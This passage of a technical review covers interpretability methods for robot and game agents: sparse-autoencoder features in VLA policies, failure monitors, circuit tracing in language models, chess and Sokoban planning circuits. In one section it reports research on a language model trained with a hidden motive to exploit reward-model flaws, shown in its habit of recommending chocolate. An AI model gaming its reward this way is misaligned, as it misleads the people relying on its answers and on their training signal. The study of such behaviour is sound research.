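A simpler test in the same paper removed the instruction without changing the network. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, still succeeded on 96% of attempts in a group of tasks where the scene makes the goal clear. In a group where the scene does not make the goal clear, its success fell from 98.8% to 12%. A feature for "the instruction mentions soup" could therefore be labeled accurately in both groups but affect the agent's actions in only one.

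### Names that have to pass a test

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) replaces hand labelling with a fixed rule. Its method, MIND, trains a single dictionary on the vectors for image patches, instruction words and parts of the upcoming movement, without averaging them. For OpenVLA the dictionary has 16,384 features, of which about 40 to 50 are active on each vector.

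The researchers listed their concepts before they examined any activations. Some concepts describe the current state, such as "bowl grasped", and others describe a decision, such as "gripper closing next". In simulation, the simulator provides data on whether each concept is true at every step. For each feature and concept, they calculated precision, as Tan and colleagues did, and recall, which is how often the feature is active when the concept is true.

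A feature was named after a concept only if the match had at least 90% precision, at least 5% recall and at least 50 activations. Several minimum strengths for counting a feature as active were tried, and the qualifying concept with the highest recall was chosen. The name then had to meet the same standards on held-out episodes. The activations had to come from at least five episodes, with no more than half from any one episode.

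Because the recall threshold is low, a feature can be named after a concept even if it is inactive in most cases where the concept is true. Suppose the gripper is about to close in 2,000 cases, and a feature is active in 120 cases, 110 of them just before the gripper closes. Its precision is 92% and its recall is only 5.5%, but it can still be named "gripper closing next". When such a feature is active, the concept is very probably true, but we can infer little from its inactivity. Several features can share a name, and together they cover some of the cases that a single feature misses.

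For OpenVLA, each dictionary had 15 to 31 decision features and 13 to 28 state features that kept their names when the robot started from new positions. The researchers applied the same rule to individual neurons, raw activation coordinates, random directions and a dictionary trained on an untrained copy of the policy, and no names held. The untrained copy serves the same purpose as Anthropic's shuffled transformer. Since no names held for that copy, the named features depend on what the policy learned.

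The advantage was smaller in policies with an action expert. In simulation, features in the π0.5 dictionaries matched 42 to 53 concepts per task, compared with 13 to 16 for raw coordinates and 8 to 11 for random directions. In LingBot-VLA, a policy for two-armed robots, dictionary features matched 37 to 39 of 74 concepts on a pot-lifting task, while raw coordinates matched up to 29. Many of the concepts that raw coordinates matched concerned the coming movement, which the action expert is about to output anyway. A dictionary also has four times as many features as its layer has coordinates, so it has more chances of a match.

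### Are most features memorized?

Ahmed and colleagues present their named features as a reply to Swann and colleagues, who had concluded that the large majority of features in these policies were memorized. By this they meant tied to a particular episode, a particular scene or a narrow version of a task. Swann and colleagues labelled 15 general and 15 memorized features by hand and trained a classifier on four statistics. For policies trained on LIBERO, a feature counts as general if this score is positive:

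−4.20 + 1.89o + 1.80c + 0.52a − 0.36r

Here c is the share of episodes in which the feature is active at all. Averaged over those episodes, o is the number of times the feature switches on, a is its peak strength, and r is the length of an active spell as a share of the episode. A separate classifier handled DROID, a collection of recordings of real robots in many places.

| Policy and data | Features | Classified as general |
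|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 7,175 | 188 (2.6%) |
| π0.5, DROID | 6,649 | 719 (10.8%) |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 9,389 | 42 (0.4%) |

The classifier can mislabel features that respond to rare events. Suppose the robot opens a drawer in 10% of episodes, and a feature is briefly active every time it does, whatever the drawer looks like. With o = 1, c = 0.1, a = 0.5 and r = 0.05, the score is about −1.9, so the classifier labels the feature as memorized. Swann and colleagues acknowledge that some seemingly general features are misclassified for this reason.

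They suggest reading the results as a comparison between datasets, but the use of a different classifier for each dataset complicates that too. The DROID score is −1.78 + 0.74o + 2.36c + 0.35a − 1.04r. A feature with o = 1.2, c = 0.5, a = 0.5 and r = 0.05 scores −0.8 on the LIBERO classifier and +0.4 on the DROID one, so identical statistics can count as memorized in one row of the table and general in the other. This may account for part of the difference between the first two rows. The evidence that longer fine-tuning makes features less general is also thin. The median probability of being general was 0.190 after 10,000 steps and 0.181 after 90,000. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) has since used the same four statistics and three others to classify features in more robot models.

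Ahmed and colleagues argue that the memorization result depends on how Swann and colleagues built their dictionaries and labels, particularly their choice to average all the vectors at each step. Grant, Zhao and Wang's results give this some support. When they replaced π0.5's activations with reconstructions from an autoencoder trained on averaged action vectors, the model's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, although the autoencoder explained over 95% of the variance in its own input. In SmolVLA, averaging made no difference. But Swann and colleagues also tried dictionaries that kept the words separate and averaged only within each camera image, and found the features generally less interpretable.

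The counts from the two studies do not conflict. At most 59 of the 16,384 features in an OpenVLA dictionary (0.36%) kept their names at new starting positions, and Swann and colleagues classified about the same share, 0.4%, as general. But the studies measured different properties. A feature that is active in every task can lack a name in MIND because its concept wasn't on the list. Swann and colleagues might well call a feature memorized if it is active in only one task, even if it keeps its name when the robot starts that task from new positions.

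The held-out episodes are also a better test of the names than of the policy. For OpenVLA, they include a tenth task that Ahmed and colleagues left out when training their dictionary and naming its features. But the policy had already been fine-tuned for that group of tasks, presumably on demonstrations of all ten, so it could have memorized the tenth as thoroughly as the others. MIND shows that some features can be named reliably in a policy that generalizes poorly, but it doesn't show that most of what the policy learned is general. Training both kinds of dictionary on the same activations and applying both standards to every feature would settle more of the dispute.

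### Clamping the named features

In MIND, a feature's name describes only when the feature is active. To test the features' effects, Ahmed and colleagues clamped them at 1.5 times their highest recorded values while OpenVLA performed the tenth task. They measured the share of steps on which the arm moved in the named direction, using six to eight starting positions per group of tasks. The table gives six of the 14 results. "Other features" were also clamped at 1.5 times their own maximums, and the "fitted direction" comes from a regression trained on the movement labels.

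| Movement (task group) | No clamp | Named feature | Other features | Fitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards +x (Spatial) | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Towards −x (Spatial) | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Towards +y (Goal) | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Turn (Goal) | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Down (Spatial) | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.97 |
| Down (Object) | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

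For 12 of the 14 movements, the clamp raised the share from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92; the last two rows show the exceptions. Random directions of the same size had little effect, so the result is specific to the chosen features. On the 12 successful movements, a feature found without labels steered the arm about as well as a direction fitted for that purpose.

One result suggests that features with the same name can differ in what they do. Adding together the directions of all the features named for moving towards −x in the Spatial group raised the share only to 0.20, while clamping the single feature raised it to 0.99. Some of the clamped features had names that did not hold. When no name for a movement held, the researchers clamped the feature that best matched the movement, provided its precision was above 50%.

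These clamps went beyond the features' recorded range, so suppressing features is a better test of whether the policy normally relies on them. Jin and colleagues tried this in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026). According to Grant, Zhao and Wang, suppressing features that line up with events in the robot's behaviour lowered the success rates of both OpenVLA and π0.5. A lower success rate is fairly weak evidence for a feature's label. The evidence would be more convincing if removing a "grasp" feature mainly caused failed grasps, as with the buzzsaw feature in CoinRun.

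The 14 clamped concepts are also all arm movements. None of them is the gripper closing or a state, such as "gripper near the bowl", although MIND uses both kinds of concept to explain failures.

### A feature that pushed the wrong way

On π0.5, the same experiment gave the opposite result. The feature named for movement towards +x was active when the arm was about to move that way, but clamping it cut the share of steps towards +x from 0.36 to 0.06. When random features were clamped, the share was 0.48.

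Ahmed and colleagues calculated the gradient of the action, the direction in which a small change to the activation most increases movement towards +x. The named feature pointed somewhat against this direction, as did all nine named features they tested and four supervised probes for the same kinds of decision. They conclude that the name is correct and that the reversal lies in how π0.5 encodes its decisions.

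The probes are good evidence that the sparse autoencoder didn't create the reversal. The rest of the explanation mostly restates the finding, since it gives no reason why a network would encode decisions backwards. The directions are also only weakly opposed to the gradient. Their cosines with it lie between −0.08 and −0.26, so at most 7% (0.26²) of a direction's squared length lies along the gradient. The named features therefore mostly point in directions that have little immediate effect on the movement.

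There may be a simpler cause in the way π0.5 produces actions. It starts with random noise and turns it into a finished action over ten steps, a method called flow matching. At each step, the partly finished action goes back into the action expert. In the simplest version, the partly finished action y is a mixture of the noise n and the final action a:

y = (1 − s)n + sa

where s rises from 0 to 1. The network learns to output the velocity a − n, which is equal to (a − y)/(1 − s). For a given target a, a larger y therefore calls for a smaller velocity.

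Suppose that s = 0.9, the partly finished movement y is 0.45 along the x-axis, and the network's target is 0.50. The velocity is 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, and a final step of length 0.1 brings the movement to 0.50. If someone raises the network's internal copy of y to 0.55 but leaves the real y at 0.45, the network computes the velocity as if the movement had overshot the target. The velocity becomes −0.5, and the movement ends at 0.40.

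A feature that tracks the partly finished action would predict movement towards +x very well, yet push the arm towards −x when clamped. A supervised probe would pick up the same signal. Ahmed and colleagues found that in the physical robot's action expert, 57% to 59% of the variance at the last step copies the action the expert writes. They warn that feature names there mix the decision with its fed-back input, but they don't offer this as the reason for the reversal. Changing the partly finished action while keeping the image and instruction the same would test this explanation. If the "+x" feature follows the change, it tracks the fed-back action and isn't the source of the decision. Clamping only at the first step, when the fed-back input is pure noise, would also separate the two.

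Predicting the clamp's effect from the label gives the wrong answer, even though the label had high precision on held-out episodes. The features that best predicted a movement were also not the ones that best produced it. Most of the features closest to the gradient for +x were labelled "−x", with precisions of only 4% to 37%. Clamping one of these features raised the share of steps towards +x from 36% to 100%, and the policy's task success fell from 100% to zero.

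### Detecting a failure and explaining it

MIND also uses the named features to watch for failures while the robot works. The monitor records whether each feature is active, how often it has been active over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it has switched on or off. A classifier raises an alarm based on this record.

To get enough failures from π0.5, the researchers moved and turned the objects until 30% of attempts failed. On held-out attempts, the monitor that used named features had an AUROC of 0.991, where 0.5 is guessing, and one that used the full activations had 0.988. With 77 failures and 88 successes, that difference is too small to favor either monitor. At the chosen alarm settings, the named-feature monitor detected 99% of failures and raised false alarms on 3% of successes, compared with 95% and 6% for the full-activation monitor. Rogers and colleagues had also found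 that features predicted failure about as well as raw activations.

Scores near 1 are easier to reach when failed attempts continue to the step limit, because they then contain many frames recorded after things have gone wrong. In LingBot-VLA's two tasks, the researchers scored only the opening frames so that an attempt's length couldn't raise the score. The named features scored 0.58 and 0.72. On the physical robot, where an operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, the main monitor scored 0.70 on a stove task and 0.60 on a cup-stacking task, and both confidence intervals included the score expected from guessing.

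Explaining a failure is harder, and MIND was much worse at it. The basic alarm score is a weighted sum, so the researchers can split it exactly into contributions from each concept. A language model then writes a short diagnosis from these contributions and the times when each concept's features were active. In one failure, the largest contributions came from the inactivity of features that are normally always active (32%) and from the decision to close the gripper (30%). No feature for "bowl grasped" had become active, so the diagnosis was that the policy had closed the gripper too early.

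The diagnosis matched the simulator's classification of the failure type in 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, and a mechanical rule applied to the same record matched it in 16. On π0.5, the diagnosis was right for 33% of detected failures and the rule for 36%. Between 85% and 89% of the language model's answers about OpenVLA matched the record, so most of the problem lies in the record. Ahmed and colleagues say that their concepts don't cover the task phases needed to tell the failures apart.

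A marker of failure is enough to raise an alarm, but a diagnosis requires the right features to be active at the right times. It also often relies on treating an inactive feature as evidence that the policy didn't represent something, which is risky with a recall threshold of 5%. The contributions also show only what raised the alarm. Testing whether closing too early caused a failure would require suppressing the gripper-closing feature at that moment and checking whether the robot then grasped the bowl.

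A feature can also be active when the concept it represents is absent. On the physical robot, the diagnosis was right for 3 of the 8 stove failures that the researchers could score. The main error was confusing failures to grasp the pot lid with failures to place it after grasping it. The features for holding the lid had been briefly active in attempts where the robot never held it.

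## Circuit tracing in language models and what carries over to agents

Clamping a feature tests one link between that feature and the behaviour, but an explanation of a failure usually has several links. For example, the features for holding a pot lid might become active too early and trigger the placing movement, which leaves the lid on the table. Researchers who study language models have developed ways to trace such chains from the input, through intermediate features, to the output. They call the result a circuit, meaning the components and connections that carry out a particular computation.

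### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) traced circuits in Pythia-70M, a small open language model. They trained sparse autoencoders on the attention output, neuron output and residual stream of every layer, then treated each feature and each reconstruction error as a node in a graph.

One task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. The researchers compared pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measured the output m as log P(are) − log P(is). The exact way to find a node's effect is to patch its value from the plural input into the run on the singular one and see how much m changes. That takes a separate run for every node, so they estimated the effect instead:

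effect ≈ (value on the plural input − value on the singular input) × sensitivity of m to the node

If a feature has a strength of 0 on the singular input and 2 on the plural one, and the sensitivity is 0.4, its estimated effect is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. A single backward pass gives the sensitivities for all nodes. The estimated effects were too low in the earliest layers, so the researchers averaged the sensitivity over ten points between the two values, much as the CoinRun team did with integrated gradients. They kept the nodes and connections with the largest effects.

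To test a circuit, they set every node outside it to its average value and calculated

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

where "empty" is the network with all its nodes at their averages. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model. On held-out sentences, fewer than 100 feature nodes accounted for most of the performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Ablating just a few of the circuit's nodes eliminated the model's performance on the task.

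The comparison with neurons makes the features look somewhat better than they are. Each error node is a whole vector that nobody can interpret, and removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. Marks and colleagues also measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, because earlier nodes tend to handle specific words. For sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", they raised the threshold until the circuit was small enough to label by hand. That circuit had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, so it accounts for only about a fifth of the model's performance. Their diagram of it is easy to follow, and shows the model detecting whether the subject is singular or plural, carrying that information past the clause and promoting the matching verb.

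### Removing an unintended cue

The same paper describes a problem very similar to that of the coin and the wall. The researchers trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses, so gender and profession predicted the training labels equally well. They traced the classifier's circuit, read examples for each of the circuit's 67 features, and ablated the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. They tested the edited classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

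| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Ablated, then retrained on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier mostly predicted gender. After the ablation, its output carried little information about gender, and its accuracy on profession rose by 27 points. This result is strong evidence for the labels, because a person had to rely on them to choose which features to remove, without seeing any data that separated gender from profession.

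One could try the same with a CoinRun agent by ablating its features for the end wall and keeping those for the coin. But Pythia was trained on a large and varied collection of text, in which plenty of nurses are men. An agent that has only seen the coin against the wall may not represent the two separately, and even if it does, the autoencoder may merge them. In either case, there would be no separate wall feature to ablate.

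### The replacement model

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations before and after a block of neurons, but not how the block turns one into the other. A transcoder is a sparse network that learns to reproduce the block's output from its input. Each feature has an input direction and an output direction, so a researcher can calculate how strongly one feature feeds another.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the neuron output of that layer and every later one. If a₁ is the list of feature strengths at layer 1, the reconstruction of the neuron output at layer 3 is

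ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

where each D is a matrix of learned writing directions. Training minimises the reconstruction error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

The researchers replace all the neurons with the transcoder and call the result a replacement model. In an 18-layer research model, the best replacement gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were easy for the original. A replacement that differs from the original this often is still a poor basis for explaining it, so the researchers build a corrected version for each prompt they study. They add the reconstruction error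 back at every layer and token. They also freeze the normalisation scaling factors and the attention patterns, which set how much each token draws on earlier ones. The corrected version then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This would happen even with a bad transcoder, so the match is not evidence that the two models compute the output in the same way.

### From graph to intervention

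With those parts frozen, each feature's input is a simple sum, and every term in the sum becomes a connection in an "attribution graph". The connection from a source feature s to a target feature t has the value

A = (strength of s) × (weight from s to t)

Suppose the target becomes active when its input exceeds 2. One source has a strength of 3 and a weight of 1.0, so it contributes 3.0. A second source contributes −1.0, and an error node contributes 0.5. The total is 2.5, so the target is active, but it would be inactive without the first source. The graph also has nodes for the words of the prompt and for the likely output tokens. Error nodes feed into other nodes but have no inputs, so any path traced back to one ends there without an explanation.

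A graph for a short prompt can have millions of connections. The researchers prune it by keeping the nodes and connections that most influence the output, counting all paths. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explained. They then group features with similar roles into "supernodes" by hand. When the 18-layer model completed the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts. The researchers grouped these features because only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym. *ADAG* (2026) automates both grouping and labelling.

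The last step is to go back to the original model, suppress a group of features and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) does this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin", and another directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is close to an interchange intervention, because the graph specifies both the intermediate step and the expected effect of changing it.

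### Planning a rhyme

In the best-known example, the model continued "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When Lindsey and colleagues traced the graph back from "rabbit", they found that an important part of it ran through the line break, before the second line began. There, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line. The researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme only on reaching the last word.

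To test this, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature found in another poem. They made this change at one token at a time, and it affected the final word only at the line break. A second graph, traced back from the word "like", included the same "rabbit" features, and suppressing them led the model to write a different transition that suited "habit". The features therefore influenced the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

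The model also wrote the whole line again after the change. In 25 other poems, injecting the "rabbit" or "green" feature made the line end with that word in 70% of cases. One published line from the "rabbit" condition ends with "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents some of the animal's meaning as well as the word. Of all these tests, rewriting the line is the closest to a closed-loop test on an agent.

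The example is useful for studying agents because the plan appears several words before the action. If a feature is active well before an agent turns left, and changes both the turn and the steps leading up to it, it is a much better candidate for a plan than one active only just before the turn. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) mentions two similar conditions from other work on rhyming: the planned word must be predictable before the model writes it, and the plan must affect what the model writes. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes planning circuits in other language models that resemble those in Haiku.

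### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They found features for planned words in about half the poems. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

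Error nodes account for some of the gaps. In one example graph from the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output came from the words of the prompt and 39% from error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% came from the words. Errors are worst on unusual inputs. When someone hid a request for malware in scrambled text, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. An agent's transcoder would probably also be least accurate in unfamiliar situations.

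Freezing attention also hides why the model attends to a particular word. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction comes from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to it because the word before it was "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues call such graphs essentially useless in some cases. Their interventions also held attention fixed, so they couldn't detect effects that depend on changes in attention.

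In principle, attention can be traced by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the attended position. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs for every attention head and pair of positions. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for building attribution graphs, cites a follow-up on attention and feature interactions. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the graphs to the kind of model that underlies many robot policies, but keeps attention frozen. Attention may be the interesting part for a robot, since it could determine whether the policy attends to the object or to where the object used to be.

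A graph also shows only active features. In the earlier example of the wall feature that suppresses "obstacle, so jump", the suppressed feature wouldn't appear. Researchers can add inactive features to the graph, but they have to guess which ones matter.

The most basic criticism is that the transcoder might reproduce the neurons' output through a different computation. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer show features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other over several layers. A cross-layer transcoder replaces the chain of Copenhagen features with features in layer 1. This makes the graph easier to read, but if the original model has the longer chain, the graph misrepresents how the model works.

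Ameisen and colleagues measured how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions. Across pairs of features, the graph's estimate of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature on the second. When they made the same change in the corrected replacement model and the original model, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew much larger over further layers. The case studies are also a less strict test than they appear, because the researchers usually changed whole groups of features, often by pushing them to negative values that never occur naturally, and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

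Tracing the neurons themselves, as *ADAG* does, can avoid the replacement model. Marks and colleagues needed far more neurons than features, but *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) takes the opposite view in its title. Neurons may suit small game agents, since most of the patterns in the CoinRun network were already close to single channels.

### Circuits in networks trained by reward

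Lindsey and colleagues also traced a language model trained partly with reinforcement learning. It had a hidden motive to exploit flaws in reward models, as did the model that put chocolate in recipes in Anthropic's later test. The traced model answered "Chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup.

Features for reward-model flaws contributed only weakly to this answer. Most of the support for "chocolate" came directly from ordinary cooking features, such as one for herbs. The researchers infer that the model had learned a habit of mentioning chocolate in training, alongside the more general motive. Yet suppressing the flaw features changed the answer to "vegetables", so a path that looks weak in the graph can still determine the output when the alternatives are close. The training combined imitation with reward, and the graph can't separate their effects.

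Outside language models, the closest example as of October 2026 seems to be a study of the self-taught chess program Leela Chess Zero. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, replaced its neurons with transcoders and its attention with a sparse equivalent. Each attention feature computes one number v for every square of the board, and its strength at square i is

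zᵢ = Aᵢ₁v₁ + Aᵢ₂v₂ + … + Aᵢ₆₄v₆₄

where the A values say how much square i draws on each of the others. The terms of the sum show which square the information came from.

To build a circuit for a move, the researchers subtract each active feature's contribution from the network's activations and record how much the move's probability changes. They keep the features with the largest effects, then remove each one and measure how much the later ones change. Attention can respond normally to these removals, and each connection is an effect measured in the original network rather than calculated in a replacement network.

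The main example is a position in which White's queen can give checkmate by taking a pawn on h7. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture. The move is checkmate only if the black rook doesn't defend h7. One feature represented the squares the rook covers, and it was active on g7 but not on h7. Copying its value from g7 to h7 lowered the probability of the mating move to 9.3%, as one would expect if the network now treated the pawn as defended.

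The researchers also noticed that White's pawn on g2 was holding the network back, although it has nothing to do with the mate.

| Move | Original | Pawn taken off the board | Pawn feature ablated on g2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7 (checkmate) | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7 | 35.8% | 0.26% | 1.20% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.61% | 0.28% |

The last two columns are so similar that the feature must be how the network registers this pawn when it chooses a move. Lin and colleagues also claim that the network overvalues defence, which makes it less sensitive to an immediate win. The evidence for the intermediate steps is much weaker. Ablating the pawn feature raised the probability of the mating move by about 62 percentage points, but suppressing the queen-exchange feature that supposedly transmits this effect raised it by only 3.6. Copying a rook-threat feature to g7, another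 step in the account, lowered the probability of the preferred pawn capture by 3.2 points, whereas ablating the pawn feature lowered it by nearly 35. Most of the effect must pass through something else, or through several features at once.

Over many positions, the circuits for the network's top two moves shared only 7% of their features. A circuit for the chosen move therefore explains little about why the network rejected the alternative, and explaining the choice requires both circuits. The study also covers only a single evaluation of a position. In a full game, Leela uses tree search, so its final move depends on a sequence of network runs, and each circuit covers only one of them.

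### Memory, continuous actions and value

An attribution graph starts from the input and ends at one output. Many agents also have a memory that carries information from one step to the next, including an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, in which researchers have found a planning circuit. A graph for one step would treat this memory as given. Researchers could trace further back by laying out a copy of the network for each step and tracing through all the copies, but reconstruction errors would then have many more layers over which to grow. Many recurrent networks also use gates to control how much of the old memory is kept. Freezing the gates would make the tracing linear, but it would hide why the agent kept one piece of information and not another, just as freezing attention hides why the model attended to "Sally".

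Language-model agents often store their memory as text outside the network. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) traces these agents with transcoders and builds one circuit per prompt. If an agent writes down a fact in one prompt and reads it in another, the explanation has to connect two circuits through the stored text.

Choosing which output to trace also takes more care. A feature that adds 2 to the scores of both "right" and "jump" has a strong connection to each, but doesn't change which is more likely. When there are only a few possible actions, tracing the difference between two scores works better. A robot arm outputs several continuous numbers, and each needs its own graph. *DifFRACT* (2026) built attribution graphs for image generators, which, like π0.5, refine a continuous output step by step. It found that the main influence shifts from the text to the partly finished image.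 A similar graph for π0.5 could test whether the feature that predicted movement towards +x but pushed the arm the other way was tracking the partly refined action fed back into the model.

An actor and a critic that share layers also need separate graphs, because a feature such as "end wall" may affect only one of them. The critic's value estimates may still help explain why the agent learned to run right, since they guide the actor's training. But they do so through weight updates, which a graph of the finished network can't show.

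### Paths through the environment

The hardest part of the mechanism to trace lies outside the network. Suppose a feature with strength z is active at step 1, where the agent takes action a₁. At step 2 the agent has a memory h and a new observation o₂, and takes action a₂. For small changes, the feature's effect on the second action is

∂a₂/∂z = (∂a₂/∂h)(∂h/∂z) + (∂a₂/∂o₂)(∂o₂/∂a₁)(∂a₁/∂z)

The first term is the path through the memory and the second is the path through the environment. The network's weights and activations provide every factor except ∂o₂/∂a₁, which measures how the action changes what the agent sees next. In a game this factor usually doesn't exist, because an agent can't jump slightly more or partly hit an enemy. A graph for one action leaves out the second path.

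A researcher with a simulator can measure it by intervention instead. In an invented example, ablating a feature for one step lowers the probability of moving right five steps later from 0.90 to 0.50. The researcher repeats the ablation from the same saved state with the same random events, but makes the agent take the actions it took without the ablation for those five steps. The observations stay the same, so only the memory can carry the effect. If the probability now falls only to 0.85, most of the effect came through the environment, and the explanation has to include what the agent did differently and what it saw as a result.

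This separates the two kinds of path over a short stretch, but an episode has far too many combinations to test. If an effect can pass through either the memory or the environment at each of 20 steps, it can take 2²⁰ possible routes, or about a million. A researcher would have to pick a few decisive moments, such as the fork where a maze agent turns towards the cheese or the corner, trace the circuit for those actions, and use closed-loop tests for the rest of the episode.

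## The Sokoban agent: a sparse autoencoder checked against a known mechanism

Researchers who study an agent's features usually have no independent account of how its network works, so they can't check whether a sparse autoencoder has found the parts that matter. An agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban is an exception. In 2024 a team trained sparse autoencoders on its network, and in 2025 an overlapping team worked out much of how the same network plans by reading its channels and weights directly. The features can therefore be compared with that mechanism.

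### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained an agent on 900,000 computer-generated levels, each a 10-by-10 grid with four boxes and four targets. The agent received a reward of 10 for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushed onto a target. It lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

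The agent's network has 1.29 million parameters and follows the DRC(3,3) design, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its core is a stack of three recurrent convolutional layers, each with 32 channels the size of the board. The network runs through the stack three times before each move, for a total of nine layers of computation. The layers keep their hidden state, the numbers in their channels, from one move to the next. A small final network turns the last layer's state into a move and a value estimate.

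The agent has no planning module, meaning no built-in model of the game's rules and no search procedure like Leela's. It learned from reward alone over about 2 billion steps, then solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of medium-difficulty ones. When the researchers made it wait six steps before its first move, it solved 81.3% of the medium-difficulty levels.

The agent also sometimes walked in a circle early in a level, despite the penalty for each step. When the researchers replaced these circles with waiting steps, the agent then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of cases. The circles apparently gave the agent more time to compute.

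### Reading the plan with probes

To find out whether the network stores a plan, Taufeeque and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden state at each square. The box-direction probe predicts whether the agent will later push a box off that square and, if so, in which direction. The agent-direction probe makes the same kind of prediction for the agent's own moves. The ideas for both probes came from *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), which studied a different DRC agent trained for 250 million steps.

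A probe can score well by computing the answer itself, so Bush and colleagues also trained probes on the raw board. These did much worse. The probes on the hidden state had only 160 parameters (32 channels times five outcomes), far too few to solve a level. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the probes predicted its later moves more accurately, as expected if the network were improving a plan during those steps.

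Taufeeque and colleagues then tested whether the network uses what the probes read. If h is the hidden state at a square and p is the probe's direction for, say, "push left", the probe's score for that outcome is h · p. They made the smallest change to h that raises the score to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h · p) / ‖p‖²

For example, let h = (1, 0), p = (3, 4) and α = 8. The score is 3, so the edit must raise it by 5. Since ‖p‖² = 25, the edit adds one fifth of p, which gives h′ = (1.6, 0.8) and a score of 8. The researchers chose this method because adding a fixed multiple of p had made the agent act randomly.

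The table compares how well each probe predicts with how often the edits worked. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. The average effect is the share of edits that produced the intended behaviour. For the best-case effect, the researchers tried the alternatives to what the agent would have done, such as the three other directions, and counted a success if any worked.

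| What the probe reads | F1 | Average effect | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction a box will move | 86.4% | 43.7% | 77.8% |
| Direction the agent will move | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will push next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The researchers added the best-case measure because the agent refused pushes that would obviously leave a box stuck. But three tries would raise the success rate anyway. At the agent-direction probe's average success rate of 7.1%, at least one of three independent tries would succeed about 20% of the time, which is roughly the probe's best-case figure.

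The probe for the next box predicts slightly better than the one for the agent's direction, but editing along it has even less effect. Three of these probes have fairly similar F1 scores, yet editing along one of them controls the agent much better than editing along the other two. Information can therefore be easy to read from a network without giving good control over what the network does.

### When the agent's own route matters

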